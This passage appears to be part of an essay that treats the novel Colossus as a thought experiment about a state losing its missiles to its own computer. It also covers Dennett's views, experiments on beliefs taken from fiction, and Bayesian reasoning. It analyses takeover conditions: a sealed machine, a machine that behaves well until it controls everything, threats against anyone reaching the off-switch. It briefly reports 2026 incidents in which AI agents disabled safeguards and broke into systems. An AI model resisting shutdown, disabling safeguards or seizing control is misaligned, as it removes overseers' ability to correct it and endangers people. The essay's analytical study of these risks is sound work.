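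Elke Brendel defines an intuition as an attitude towards a claim that comes with a strong feeling of certainty. She traces these feelings partly to human biology and evolution and partly to training in a specialised community. People who have never studied logic, for example, feel sure that there is a set of all sets, because there are sets of books, tables and philosophers. They lose this feeling once they work through the contradictions that follow. Brendel still thinks intuitions are useful, because without them people would probably know nothing. A thought experiment is sometimes the only way for people to discover which intuitions they rely on.

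Neither of Brendel's sources of intuition is much help to an ordinary reader of *Colossus*. Humans did not evolve around thinking machines, and few readers belong to a community with experience of them. Engineers who have spent years watching AI systems go wrong might have intuitions worth consulting, and those intuitions may well differ from the reader's.

### Turning the knobs on *Colossus*

The novel has two machines, the American one gets its power all at once, nobody can repair it, its aims are inflexible, and the officials are careless. If each of these five features has one alternative, there are 32 possible stories, and Jones wrote one of them. For each change, we can ask whether the state still permanently loses its missiles to the machine.

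A state with one machine would be just as helpless as a state with two. Without Guardian there would be no quarrel over the link, but a sealed Colossus could quarrel with the government about something else. Extra machines help only if a launch requires more than one of them to agree. Suppose each machine has a one in a hundred chance of turning on its makers, independently of the others. If two machines must both agree, the chance that both turn is one in ten thousand. If ten machines can each launch alone, the chance that at least one turns is almost one in ten. But the machines may not be independent. Colossus and Guardian take the same side even though they come from rival countries.

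A gradual handover would have saved the government in Jones's novel. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian soon after it starts work, so if the President had first given it a single missile base, or dummy warheads, everyone would have learned of its interest in Guardian while they could still safely refuse. A gradual handover would fail against a machine that behaved well until it controlled everything, or if the government forgot how to run the missiles itself during the handover.

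If the hardware is repairable, the disaster is usually avoided, because the engineers can switch Colossus off when it starts making threats. But they have to be able to reach the switch before the machine can fire. Otherwise it can threaten to destroy a city if anyone goes near the switch, so a switch that takes an hour to reach is not much better than none.

A machine that was unsure of its goal, like the robot in the off-switch game, might defer to officials even if it were sealed where they couldn't reach it, unless it thought they were too error-prone to obey. The officials in *Colossus* would give it some reason to think so.

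In *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, Dennett says that ulterior motives and a drive to exist aren't crucial to making AI competent, so its builders should leave them out. That may be harder than it sounds, since some AI agents in the 2026 incidents disabled safeguards just to complete an ordinary task. A Colossus without such motives would not seize power, but it could still start a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. If a sealed machine had sole control, nobody in Petrov's position could overrule it.

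Competent officials would prevent the disaster mainly by changing the other settings. They would test the machine, hand over power slowly and keep a way in. Once Colossus has the missiles, even competent people can do very little, as Forbin discovers. A competent government might still seal the machine if it feared a surprise attack more than its own computer.

So the disaster requires a machine that has enough weapons to make a decisive threat, that nobody can stop in time, and that will not yield when its makers object. When all three conditions hold, it makes no difference whether Guardian exists or how foolish the President is. The advice to prevent them from holding at once is therefore robust. Many readers will take away a broader lesson, that a capable machine turns on its makers. That lesson is fragile, because the story no longer supports it once someone imagines the machine with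 different aims.

A story's ending can reasonably depend on its details. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* interprets Dennett's test as requiring that a verdict survive changes that look irrelevant. The seal is plainly relevant, and a story that ended the same way without it would be a worse warning. Dennett and Hofstadter admit that deciding which features of a story should count takes delicate judgement. Changing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations, since repairable hardware is of little use if a gradual handover has left nobody who knows how to repair it.

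### Dennett on machine takeover

Dennett did not expect an AI like Colossus. In *The Singularity* (Dennett 2015), he compared the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over, to an urban legend. The story is just plausible enough to repeat, and its punch line makes people shudder. Those features would make it spread whether or not it was true, so its popularity is not evidence for or against it.

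Dennett himself worried that people would hand control to machines that do not understand what they are doing. Each step makes sense when people take it. It would be foolish to do long sums on paper with a calculator available, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system with a better record than any human risks a malpractice suit. Eventually people can't manage without the machines. Dennett thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society in a few days, even though the internet has no goals. This is the gradual setting of the second knob, and here it makes the danger worse because nobody notices a moment at which to refuse.

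In 2019 Dennett debated the philosopher David Chalmers in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019). Dennett agreed that conscious AI is possible in principle but did not think this was much help in predicting the future. He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build but which he said nobody ever will, because it would be a foolish waste of money. He wanted AI systems to be tools that give advice and leave people to act on it. Chalmers doubted that people would stop there. He pointed out that navigation software used to show drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that lets the car follow it. He thought armies would have even stronger reasons not to wait for slow humans. Dennett replied that if Chalmers was right and autonomous AI was inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

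Chalmers's argument gives some independent support to the start of Jones's plot, where a government takes people out of the decision because a machine will react more reliably. Dennett's confidence, however, depended partly on estimates that now look wrong. He said people who expected autonomous AI soon were "just wrong", and put Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, at a fraction of one per cent of an intelligent conscious AI. Seven years later, AI agents were doing long tasks unsupervised, and some had broken into real organisations' computers during tests.

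In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett 2019), he recommends machines with no fear of death and "no distracting loves and hates", which is very close to the official case for Colossus in the novel. But his machines would only answer questions, and people would need a licence to operate one, which they would get by showing that they could find the machine's weaknesses. He also explains that a machine nobody can hurt is a bad partner because it can't make a credible promise. Nobody can punish it for breaking one, and even taking it apart doesn't kill it if someone has kept a copy. Jones's government is in this position once it has sealed Colossus, since it has nothing left to threaten the machine with.

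Dennett was much more alarmed by 2023, when he wrote in *The Atlantic* about "counterfeit people", AI programs that pass for humans online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them the most dangerous artefacts in human history, capable of destroying "not just economies but human freedom itself", and demanding laws against making them. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, reproduces his prediction that they will exploit people's fears and anxieties until people go along with their own subjugation. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and notes that it is scathing about an AI community that included many of Dennett's fans.

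Dennett had seen how easily people take a machine for a person. One of his teaching assistants once shook hands with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, and screamed that it was alive, although its arm was clamped to a bench. But his warning is also an intuition pump, and we can test it by varying its details. If every program had to announce that it was a program, the deception would stop, but the dependence he described in 2015 would continue, because people can depend on a calculator or a diagnostic system without mistaking it for a friend.

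### Whether to discard the novel

Dennett's treatment of another rogue machine suggests that he would have found *Colossus* useful but tested it by varying its details. *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from the 1990s that MIT Press reissued in 2020, asks whether HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be guilty of murder. Dennett considers seven things HAL might be, from a man hidden behind the panels to the computer of Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which has never had a body. He argues that the man could not work fast enough, and that programmers would need hundreds of person-centuries to write in everything HAL knows. He therefore bet that a real HAL would first have to grow up in a robot body, as the makers of the robot Cog intended it to do. The systems that now converse learned mostly from text, so he lost that bet. Varying the details of the story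 led him to a good question about where a machine gets its knowledge, but he needed facts about machines to answer it.

Two points in the essay bear on *Colossus*. The law does not require a murderer to feel anything. A cold-blooded killer needs only a purpose and some beliefs about how to achieve it, and Dennett thought many computer programs already had both, so the President is wrong to find the machine's lack of feeling reassuring. Dennett also thinks the weakest point in Clarke's story is the claim that HAL's model never makes mistakes. A program that handles open-ended problems has to take short cuts, and any short cut can go wrong. If so, sealing a capable machine makes some of its mistakes permanent, which is a reason not to seal it even if its aims are good.

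Dennett is less careful at the end, where he judges HAL by asking what he himself would do if he believed in the mission as HAL did. This may be a fair way to decide how much to blame HAL, but using it to predict what a machine will do has the same weakness as expecting Colossus to behave like a threatened dictator.

In the 2013 book, Dennett says that a well-made intuition pump can be useful even if its intuitions turn out to be doubtful, because people may then see what is wrong with its assumptions. *Colossus* is useful in this way to a reader who feels sure that any clever machine will want power, tries to say why, and finds that only Jones's plot supports the belief. Dennett also asked whether an intuition is productive, and complained that Chalmers's intuition about consciousness, that explaining everything the brain does would still leave experience unexplained, had produced no new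 predictions. The intuition from *Colossus* does suggest a prediction that engineers can test, which is that systems will resist correction more when they are surer of their goals. Williams and Barwich see Dennett's general method as using scientific findings to test and adjust intuitions.

Someone who has turned the knobs can say what would have prevented the disaster, which is a fair measure of how well they understand the scenario. They also have a narrower conditional claim than they started with, and it is easier to defend. But they have not learned how likely the disaster is. Even if 16 of the 32 versions ended badly, that would not make the chance one in two, because governments and engineers are not equally likely to choose each version.

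## What experiments show about beliefs taken from fiction

Dennett recommended varying the details of a story, but this only helps readers who stop to do it. Psychologists have studied what happens when readers don't, mostly by putting statements about the real world into short stories and testing people on them afterwards. Readers come to believe some of these statements, including false ones. This suggests that readers are bad at keeping errors out, but it doesn't show that beliefs from fiction are usually false, because the experimenters decided how many errors to put in.

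### True and false facts in short stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories and then took a general knowledge test. A character might say, for example, that he wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In another version he calls the Atlantic the largest, and in a third he doesn't name the ocean. Readers used the stories to answer the questions whether the stories were right or wrong, and they did so more after reading them twice. They knew they were using the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the answers all along, even wrong answers that people who haven't read the stories rarely give.

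A later experiment with 72 students, using two similar stories, gives an idea of the size of the effect:

| What the story contained | Correct answers | Answers with the story's error |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 51% | 4% |
| No answer | 31% | 5% |
| The error | 21% | 37% |

Readers also draw conclusions that a story doesn't state. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, split information between two sentences, so that readers had to combine them to reach the conclusion. Readers made the inference and remembered it whether it was true or false, even when many other sentences separated the two. This matters for *Colossus* because Jones never states that capable machines in general will resist their makers. However, a reader of Jones has to generalise from one invented machine, while readers in the experiment only had to deduce what followed from two sentences.

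In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories they read contained errors, but the students relied on the errors as much as before. Making the prose easier to read did not reduce this reliance either. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error did help, but according to Dreyer (2013), they still repeated about 5 per cent of the errors they had caught. In a related experiment, presenting the stories more slowly led people to reproduce more errors. This is some evidence against Vidmar's suggestion that a long novel gives readers time to weigh what they find, although a slower presentation does not give them several evenings to think between chapters.

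Readers pay some attention to who is speaking. Students repeated 53 per cent of an invented narrator's errors when she had an excellent memory and had studied her subject, and 39 per cent when she was forgetful and uninterested. Trusting the better-informed speaker would be sensible with real witnesses, but here the author supplied both the errors and the excellent memory. Similarly, Forbin is an expert on the machine in *Colossus* because Jones made him one, so his opinion of it is worth no more than Jones's.

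Readers may be more wary of science fiction. *Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which people used less misinformation from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones. *Colossus* is hard to classify because its computer was far beyond anything that existed in 1966, but its President, rival superpower and missiles were familiar from the news.

### Whether it matters that a story is fiction

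To test whether people believe a story less when they know it is made up, researchers often use "The Kidnapping", in which a radical group seizes a student who eventually learns that his parents and friends staged it. The characters also discuss real-world topics and make some false claims, for instance that mental illness is contagious. Currie and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig in which readers were *more* likely to accept such claims if they thought the story was fiction. Perhaps people read fiction less critically because they don't expect anyone to be informing them.

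Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, found that labelling a story as news or fiction made almost no difference to its effect on readers. They gave 97 students a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Half the students received it as a newspaper report and half as a short story from a fiction magazine. The two groups were equally absorbed and drew similar conclusions about violence and psychiatric patients. About a third of the students later misidentified the source or said they didn't know it. Among those who remembered it correctly, the fiction group thought violence somewhat more likely than the news group did.

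Absorption mattered more than the label. Green and Brock measured it with 15 questions, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed half of the students estimated that stabbings were more common, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference relative to how much students' answers varied. In a second experiment, with 69 students, absorbed readers also found fewer false notes in the story.

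Green and Brock asked 50 students for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story. These opinions did not predict how absorbed the students became, which suggests that people who already thought the world was violent did not find the story more absorbing. In an experiment with 258 students, instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened the story's effect on their beliefs. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but Currie and colleagues point out that the students answered immediately after reading. Someone who has just read about a murdered child may call the world dangerous because they are upset, and feel differently the next day.

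The story came from a true account in *How We Die*, a book by Sherwin Nuland, so the students who took it for a newspaper report were right that the stabbing had happened. But readers can draw a bad inference from a true story as well as from an invented one, and one stabbing is very little evidence of how common stabbings are.

### Whether the effect grows or fades

People often forget where they learned something before they forget what they learned. A reader might therefore discount a claim at first because it came from a novel, and later remember the claim but not the reason for doubting it. The novel would then be more persuasive after a few weeks than on the day the reader finished it, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.

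Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how a story's effect on beliefs changes over two weeks, using 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a version of "The Kidnapping" that was set in Heidelberg, had an added love story, and contained eight true and eight false statements. The other 23 read an unrelated story for comparison. Half the participants gave their opinions that day and half two weeks later. Reading a false statement lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale on the first day and by 0.61 points after two weeks. True statements had no clear effect, presumably because most people already believed them.

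The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew. Appel and Richter's test compared true statements with false ones, and the gap between them widened significantly, but partly because agreement with the true statements rose slightly. For the false statements alone, the increase is about one and a half times its standard error, which could well be chance with 29 readers in each group. Currie and colleagues cite a 2001 study of health information in entertainment, in which people learned facts but did not retain them well. Someone who reads *Colossus* may still be influenced by it two weeks later, but there isn't much reason to think the influence will keep growing.

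### How large the effects are and which have held up

The average effect of a story is small. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined 37 studies with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that agree with it. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. If half the people in a study read the story, a correlation of 0.17 means that a reader would agree with it more than a non-reader would in about 60 out of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

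Some results have failed to replicate. In an early experiment, false claims in "The Kidnapping" persuaded students less when the story took place at their own university, but Appel and Richter report that later experiments found persuasion in both settings. In a better-known case, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that reading literary fiction temporarily improved people's ability to tell what others were thinking and feeling. Other researchers could not reproduce this, and a later review of many studies found only a small benefit. Currie and colleagues are not surprised, since a single short reading is unlikely to change a skill much. They also mention the sceptics Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard, who think it more reasonable for now to conclude that "fictions don't impact beliefs".

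Several groups have repeatedly found that readers pick up beliefs about simple facts from fiction. The evidence that fiction changes general views of the world is mixed, and often comes from tests given straight after reading. A belief that machines will escape human control is closer to a general view than to a fact about oceans, so the large percentages in the ocean experiments probably overstate how much a novel like *Colossus* changes readers' beliefs.

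### Order and wording affect verdicts too

A reader who uses *Colossus* as a thought experiment must also reach a verdict about the case, for example that the President was wrong to give up control. As the trolley cases showed, such verdicts can depend on irrelevant factors. Borstner and Todorović also cite research in which people judged the same behaviour more unethical when its victims were identifiable. They mention two studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman that tested whether philosophical training protects people from such effects.

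In the 2012 study, the order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, and it even affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study also varied the wording, using a version of a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first, but most choose the second if the experimenter says that 400 people will die under the first, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers showed this effect too, including those who said they were experts on such questions. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce it.

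These results make it harder to trust a verdict based on one telling of a story. Jones presents the official case for Colossus first and the disaster afterwards. Someone who had read a Culture novel first might judge the same handover differently. The studies were about moral judgements, so they don't show how much order affects predictions about what a machine will do. But they suggest that a reader should be wary of a firm verdict even after careful thought, and that having a philosopher check it may not help much.

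### Fiction and views of AI

Few experiments have tested whether a novel or film changes people's views of AI risk. Most research on the subject uses surveys or interviews. For example, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) uses survey data to examine how attitudes to AI relate to following the news, watching science fiction and discussing technology. But if people who watch more science fiction have different opinions of AI, the films may have changed their opinions, or people who already held those opinions may prefer the films.

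Researchers can also ask people what influenced their views. In a survey of 151 computer science and humanities students, about two thirds said that science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. They were optimistic about uses such as healthcare but worried about misuse and loss of control. Such answers are hard to interpret. Currie and colleagues cite research showing that people are often unaware that fiction persuades them, or reluctant to admit it, though they may think it persuades others.

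*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the public depends heavily on context. This conclusion does not show whether a particular novel makes its readers more afraid of AI.

Huber describes a University of Zurich experiment in which people who had read apocalyptic nonfiction warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that stories about rogue AI distract people from more immediate problems, but readers may treat a novel differently from a warning in the news.

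Currie and colleagues cite evidence that stories with humanlike animals and objects make children more likely to attribute human qualities to real birds, whales and trains. If adults react the same way, readers of *Colossus* might mainly learn to think of computers as people, whatever they learn about control.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by randomly assigning people to read *Colossus*, a Culture novel, the hundred-word extraction or an unrelated thriller, then asking them about AI the same day and again three months later. They would need separate questions for the possibility, conditional and likelihood claims. If readers of *Colossus* gave higher answers only about likelihood, the novel would have persuaded them of the claim it supports least.

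### When fiction is a reliable source

People learn facts from fiction through the same habit that leads them to pick up errors. Many Americans know from films that people in Britain drive on the left, and they learned this in much the same way as the students picked up the error that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In the experiments in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, students studied accurate history texts and watched clips from popular films that contained both facts and errors. The clips improved their recall, a week later, of facts that appeared in both the film and the text. Marsh, Butler and Umanath (2012), in *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom*, therefore treat fiction as both a useful teaching aid and a potent source of misinformation.

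A true belief taken from a horoscope is not knowledge, because it is true only by luck. Currie and colleagues explain that many philosophers therefore ask whether the process that produced a belief is reliable. In the experiments, readers were not very good at rejecting errors, so if fiction is a reliable source, most of the reliability has to come from the author or from some later check.

An author can give readers reason to trust what a novel says in several ways. Mantel's readers can rely on the conventions of historical novels for the main events. Victor Hugo went further in *Notre-Dame de Paris*. He set out to inform readers about the cathedral's history and condition, and later restorers used what he wrote. Both authors had something real to study, and other people could check the result.

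A novelist's insight into people is harder to check. Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* describes in great detail how a father and daughter come to understand each other. Many critics admire its psychology, but Currie and colleagues doubt there is any way to tell whether real people would behave like this. A reader may find the portrayal convincing because James wrote it well.

Gregory Currie has analysed the problem more closely with Jerrold Levinson, in an article that he summarises in *Papers on learning from fiction*. A reader who learns from a novel that one kind of thing causes another has to assume that the connection holds in the story, that it holds there because the author thinks it holds in reality, and that the author is right. The third assumption is often doubtful, but Currie and Levinson are more interested in the first. What looks like cause and effect in a story may only be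 the author arranging events. For example, a proud character may be ruined only because that ending suits the theme.

In another article, Currie and Anna Ichino consider how far readers can trust authors. Trust can make people more reliable in conversation, since a person who knows that a friend relies on them has a reason to be careful. Currie and Ichino do not think readers can count on this with novelists, especially for opinions about values, which readers have little hope of checking independently.

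### Whether Jones could have been a reliable source

Jones comes closest to meeting these conditions when he writes about officials. He had been a naval commander in the Second World War, so he had seen how military organisations make decisions. He plausibly made his officials overconfident because he thought real ones were, and he may have known enough to be right. Readers can check this against the history of weapons projects.

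In Jones's novel, Colossus resists its makers when they cut the link, but this is one event in the plot and need not reflect a general rule about computers, even within the novel. Jones may have believed that real machines of this kind would behave this way, but a reader can't tell that from the book, and Jones had no such machine to learn from.

Jones could still be right. He might have reasoned from facts that people did know in 1966, such as how hard it is to change a plan once nobody has the authority to stop it. A reader could learn from that reasoning, but only by following and assessing it.

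A novelist writing in late 2026 is in a better position. They could base a machine's behaviour on incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported, and ask engineers to read the manuscript. Readers might then pick up accurate beliefs about how present systems behave, especially if the author added a note saying which events were based on real cases. The note would matter because the novelist, like Jones, would be guessing about anything beyond those cases, and the experiments suggest that readers would have trouble noticing where the guessing began.

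## How far a story should change a probability

Suppose a reader of *Colossus* starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a state will one day lose its weapons to its own computer. Psychologists can measure how far the novel moves that figure, and probability theory has a rule for how far it *should* move.

The rule compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The reader then multiplies their starting odds by it:

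odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false would multiply those odds by 10, raising them to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53 per cent. Evidence that is equally probable either way multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.

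The computer that seizes a country's missiles in *Colossus* is fictional, so the reader's evidence is that Jones wrote the novel. How much this should change the reader's probability that the danger is real depends on how likely somebody was to write such a novel if it is real, and how likely if it isn't. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89, their ratio is about 1.011, and a prior probability of 10 per cent rises to about 10.1 per cent.

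These figures are invented, but it is hard to see how the true ones could differ much from each other. A thriller writer in 1966 had a mysterious new machine, a nuclear stand-off and an old plot about a creation that turns on its maker to draw on. Those were good reasons to write *Colossus* whether or not real computers would ever behave like that.

Adding more novels doesn't help much. If a hundred novels each had a likelihood ratio of 1.011 and were independent, together they would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 25 per cent. But they aren't independent, because writers borrow from one another and publishers look for books like the ones that sold last year. Most readers also know that there are many stories about rebellious machines, so they have taken this into account before they open another one.

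### Why writers choose disaster

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues that if people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from novels and films, they will tend to overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story. He calls this good-story bias. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, but Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than the familiar plot in which heroes drive off an army of robots. He suggests giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

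A reader who follows this advice should assign a lower probability than before to a computer announcing that it rules the world, and a higher one to a failure too dull for a film. The advice doesn't imply that AI disasters are less likely overall. Bostrom thought its net effect might even be to raise the probability we assign to human extinction and similar catastrophes as a group.

People who dismiss the danger of rogue AI *because* it is science fiction also make a mistake. The existence of the novels would count against the danger only if such novels were less probable when the danger was real. If writers would produce them either way, the novels are hardly evidence in either direction.

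Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and more than half the time he raises the subject, the first thing people mention is something like the *Terminator* films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky 2007), he makes the broader argument that correcting for a taste for drama isn't enough, because a novelist has to pick one outcome and can't express uncertainty as a forecaster can, by giving several outcomes with a probability for each. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

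Yudkowsky thinks viewers of *The Terminator* treat it more like history than prophecy, as if the events had happened on some other planet. When someone proposes building a very smart AI, someone else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film. He admits to having done this himself. Someone once cited a weak character with a brain implant in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that such implants would add little to intelligence, and Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character didn't exist. The novel showed only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected of such implants.

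### When the author knows something

Vinge's choice could still be *some* evidence, if Vinge knew about the subject and wrote what he believed. The philosopher David Lewis describes a stronger case in his 1983 postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, in which an insider publishes a political exposé as a novel, with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague". Readers who know that the author is well informed can learn what really happened by working out what happens in the story.

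Suppose that an engineer who has worked on weapons computers would write a novel warning about them with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who thought the danger had a 10 per cent chance of being real should raise that to 25 per cent on hearing about the book. An article or a letter to a minister would justify the same change if the engineer were equally selective about writing it, because the reader is learning from the engineer's judgement, and the plot matters only as a sign of that judgement.

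It also matters how the reader came across the book. Suppose fifty engineers each independently have these probabilities of writing a warning. The chance that at least one of them writes is over 99 per cent whether or not the danger is real, so a reader who knows only that some engineer wrote a warning has learned almost nothing. Knowing how many of the fifty wrote one would be much more informative, because we would expect about fifteen books if the danger is real and about five if it is not.

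### The price of detail

A likelihood claim about rogue AI in general is different from a claim that things will happen as Jones describes. Here is the plot of *Colossus* in ten steps. A state builds a computer capable of running its defences, gives it sole control of the missiles, and seals it. A rival state does much the same. The machines ask for a link. The governments grant it and then cut it. The machines fire missiles to get it back. The governments give in and the sabotage fails, so Colossus ends up ruling the world. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before, all ten have a chance of

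0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. For several of these steps, 80 per cent is generous. At 70 per cent each, the total is under 3 per cent.

Every detail a writer adds can only lower the probability of the whole story, but it often makes the story feel more likely. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 students about events in the coming year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and their average answer was 2.2 per cent. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than a thousand people, and their average was 3.1 per cent. The second estimate should not have been higher, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America.

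Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that the high answer raises their estimate of both happening.

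Each person saw only one version, so the second group may have given a higher figure because their question reminded them of a cause that the first group hadn't thought of. In that case the first group's estimate was too low. The experiment shows that the two answers can't both be right, but not which was further from the truth.

A danger can be worth taking seriously even if the plot that illustrates it is improbable. A state could lose its weapons to a computer in many ways that Jones didn't describe. If there were twenty independent ways, each with a chance of only 3 per cent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 46 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who rely on scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that come from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underrate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of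 a careful plan. A state's loss of control over its own computer is a failure of a careful plan. So a reader of *Colossus* may overestimate the chance of Jones's version and underestimate the chance of all the versions together.

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object mainly to using scenarios as the chief means of judging probabilities.

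### How a story can change a mind without being data

The calculation so far treats the novel as a fact that somebody reports to the reader. But a reader also thinks while reading, and that thinking may rightly change the reader's probabilities.

First, a story can show that something is possible. Lewis says he finds it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, but that if there could be, a story could prove it. The author would discover the possibility by writing the story, and the story would demonstrate it to everyone else. This matters for the calculation because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of exactly zero. Someone who thinks, like Jones's President, that a machine without anger *can't* threaten anyone will ignore all evidence of danger until they give up that belief.

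Lewis's proof only works if the story is consistent. In some time-travel films a character dies young and also lives to be old, which doesn't prove that anyone could do both, so the reader has to check for contradictions like this. Even a sound proof of possibility shows only that the new probability should be more than zero.

A story can also give the reader a hypothesis they hadn't considered. The standard theory of probability has no rule for this, because it assumes a reasoner starts with a complete list of possibilities. Philosophers and economists who study the problem call it growing awareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when a new possibility turns up, people should take probability from the old ones in proportion, so that if one was twice as likely as another, it still is. They call this reverse Bayesianism.

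Suppose an official hears that a missile base has stopped responding to orders and thinks of two explanations, a saboteur (60 per cent) and a mistake by the crew (40 per cent). The official then remembers *Colossus*, realises that the control computer may be refusing the orders, gives this explanation a probability of 10 per cent and reduces the other two in proportion. Inspectors search the base and find neither a saboteur nor a mistake. The chance of this result is 10 per cent if a saboteur or the crew was to blame, and 90 per cent if the computer was.

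| Explanation | Before thinking of the computer | After thinking of it | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| Mistake by the crew | 40% | 36% | 20% |
| Computer refusing | not considered | 10% | 50% |

Without the third explanation, the official would have stayed at 60 and 40 per cent after the inspection, because it was equally surprising under both of the explanations they had. They learned nothing about the base from the novel, but reading it allowed them to understand what the inspection meant.

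The example depends on the 10 per cent, which the official can't get from Jones. If they had been reading a ghost story and had given 10 per cent to a ghost that leaves no trace, the same arithmetic would have made a ghost the most likely explanation. Yudkowsky raises a strong version of this worry in his essay. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A scenario as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might start at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Raising those odds to 1 to 4 would take 98 bits, and only six more would make them 16 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find out which scenarios deserve attention, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

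This is a good reason not to give a hypothesis much probability just because a novelist thought of it, but not a reason to ignore it. The official could have arrived at 10 per cent from knowing that computers sometimes fail and that this one controls the base.

A cautious official would have kept some probability for explanations they hadn't thought of. Bostrom does this in his list of ways humanity could meet with disaster, ending each category with an entry for something unforeseen. If the official had set aside 10 per cent, the probability assigned to the computer could come from that reserve, leaving the probabilities for the saboteur and the crew unchanged. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also argued against always keeping the old proportions, since a new possibility may bear on the old ones. For example, an official who realises that a computer can refuse orders may also realise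 that a saboteur could make it refuse them.

Finally, a reader may notice a consequence of what they already believed. An ideal reasoner would already know all these consequences, but real people don't. In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity implied a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over fifty years. This rightly made physicists more confident in the theory, although nobody had made a new observation. In a 1983 article, the philosopher Daniel Garber explained such cases by treating the logical connection as something people can be unsure of and then learn.

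An official might think that a country which automates its missiles has a 70 per cent chance of sealing the computer, and that any such computer has a 50 per cent chance of showing a serious fault after it takes over. If the two are independent, the official should put the chance that the computer is both sealed and seriously faulty at 35 per cent. But when a colleague asks how likely the country is to end up with a serious fault it can't repair, the official says 5 per cent. Reading about Forbin's attempts to get at the warheads may make the official notice the conflict. The official could then raise the 5 per cent, or decide that the 70 or the 50 was too high. The colleague could have prompted the same correction by multiplying the two probabilities.

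### *AI 2027*, a story with its forecasts attached

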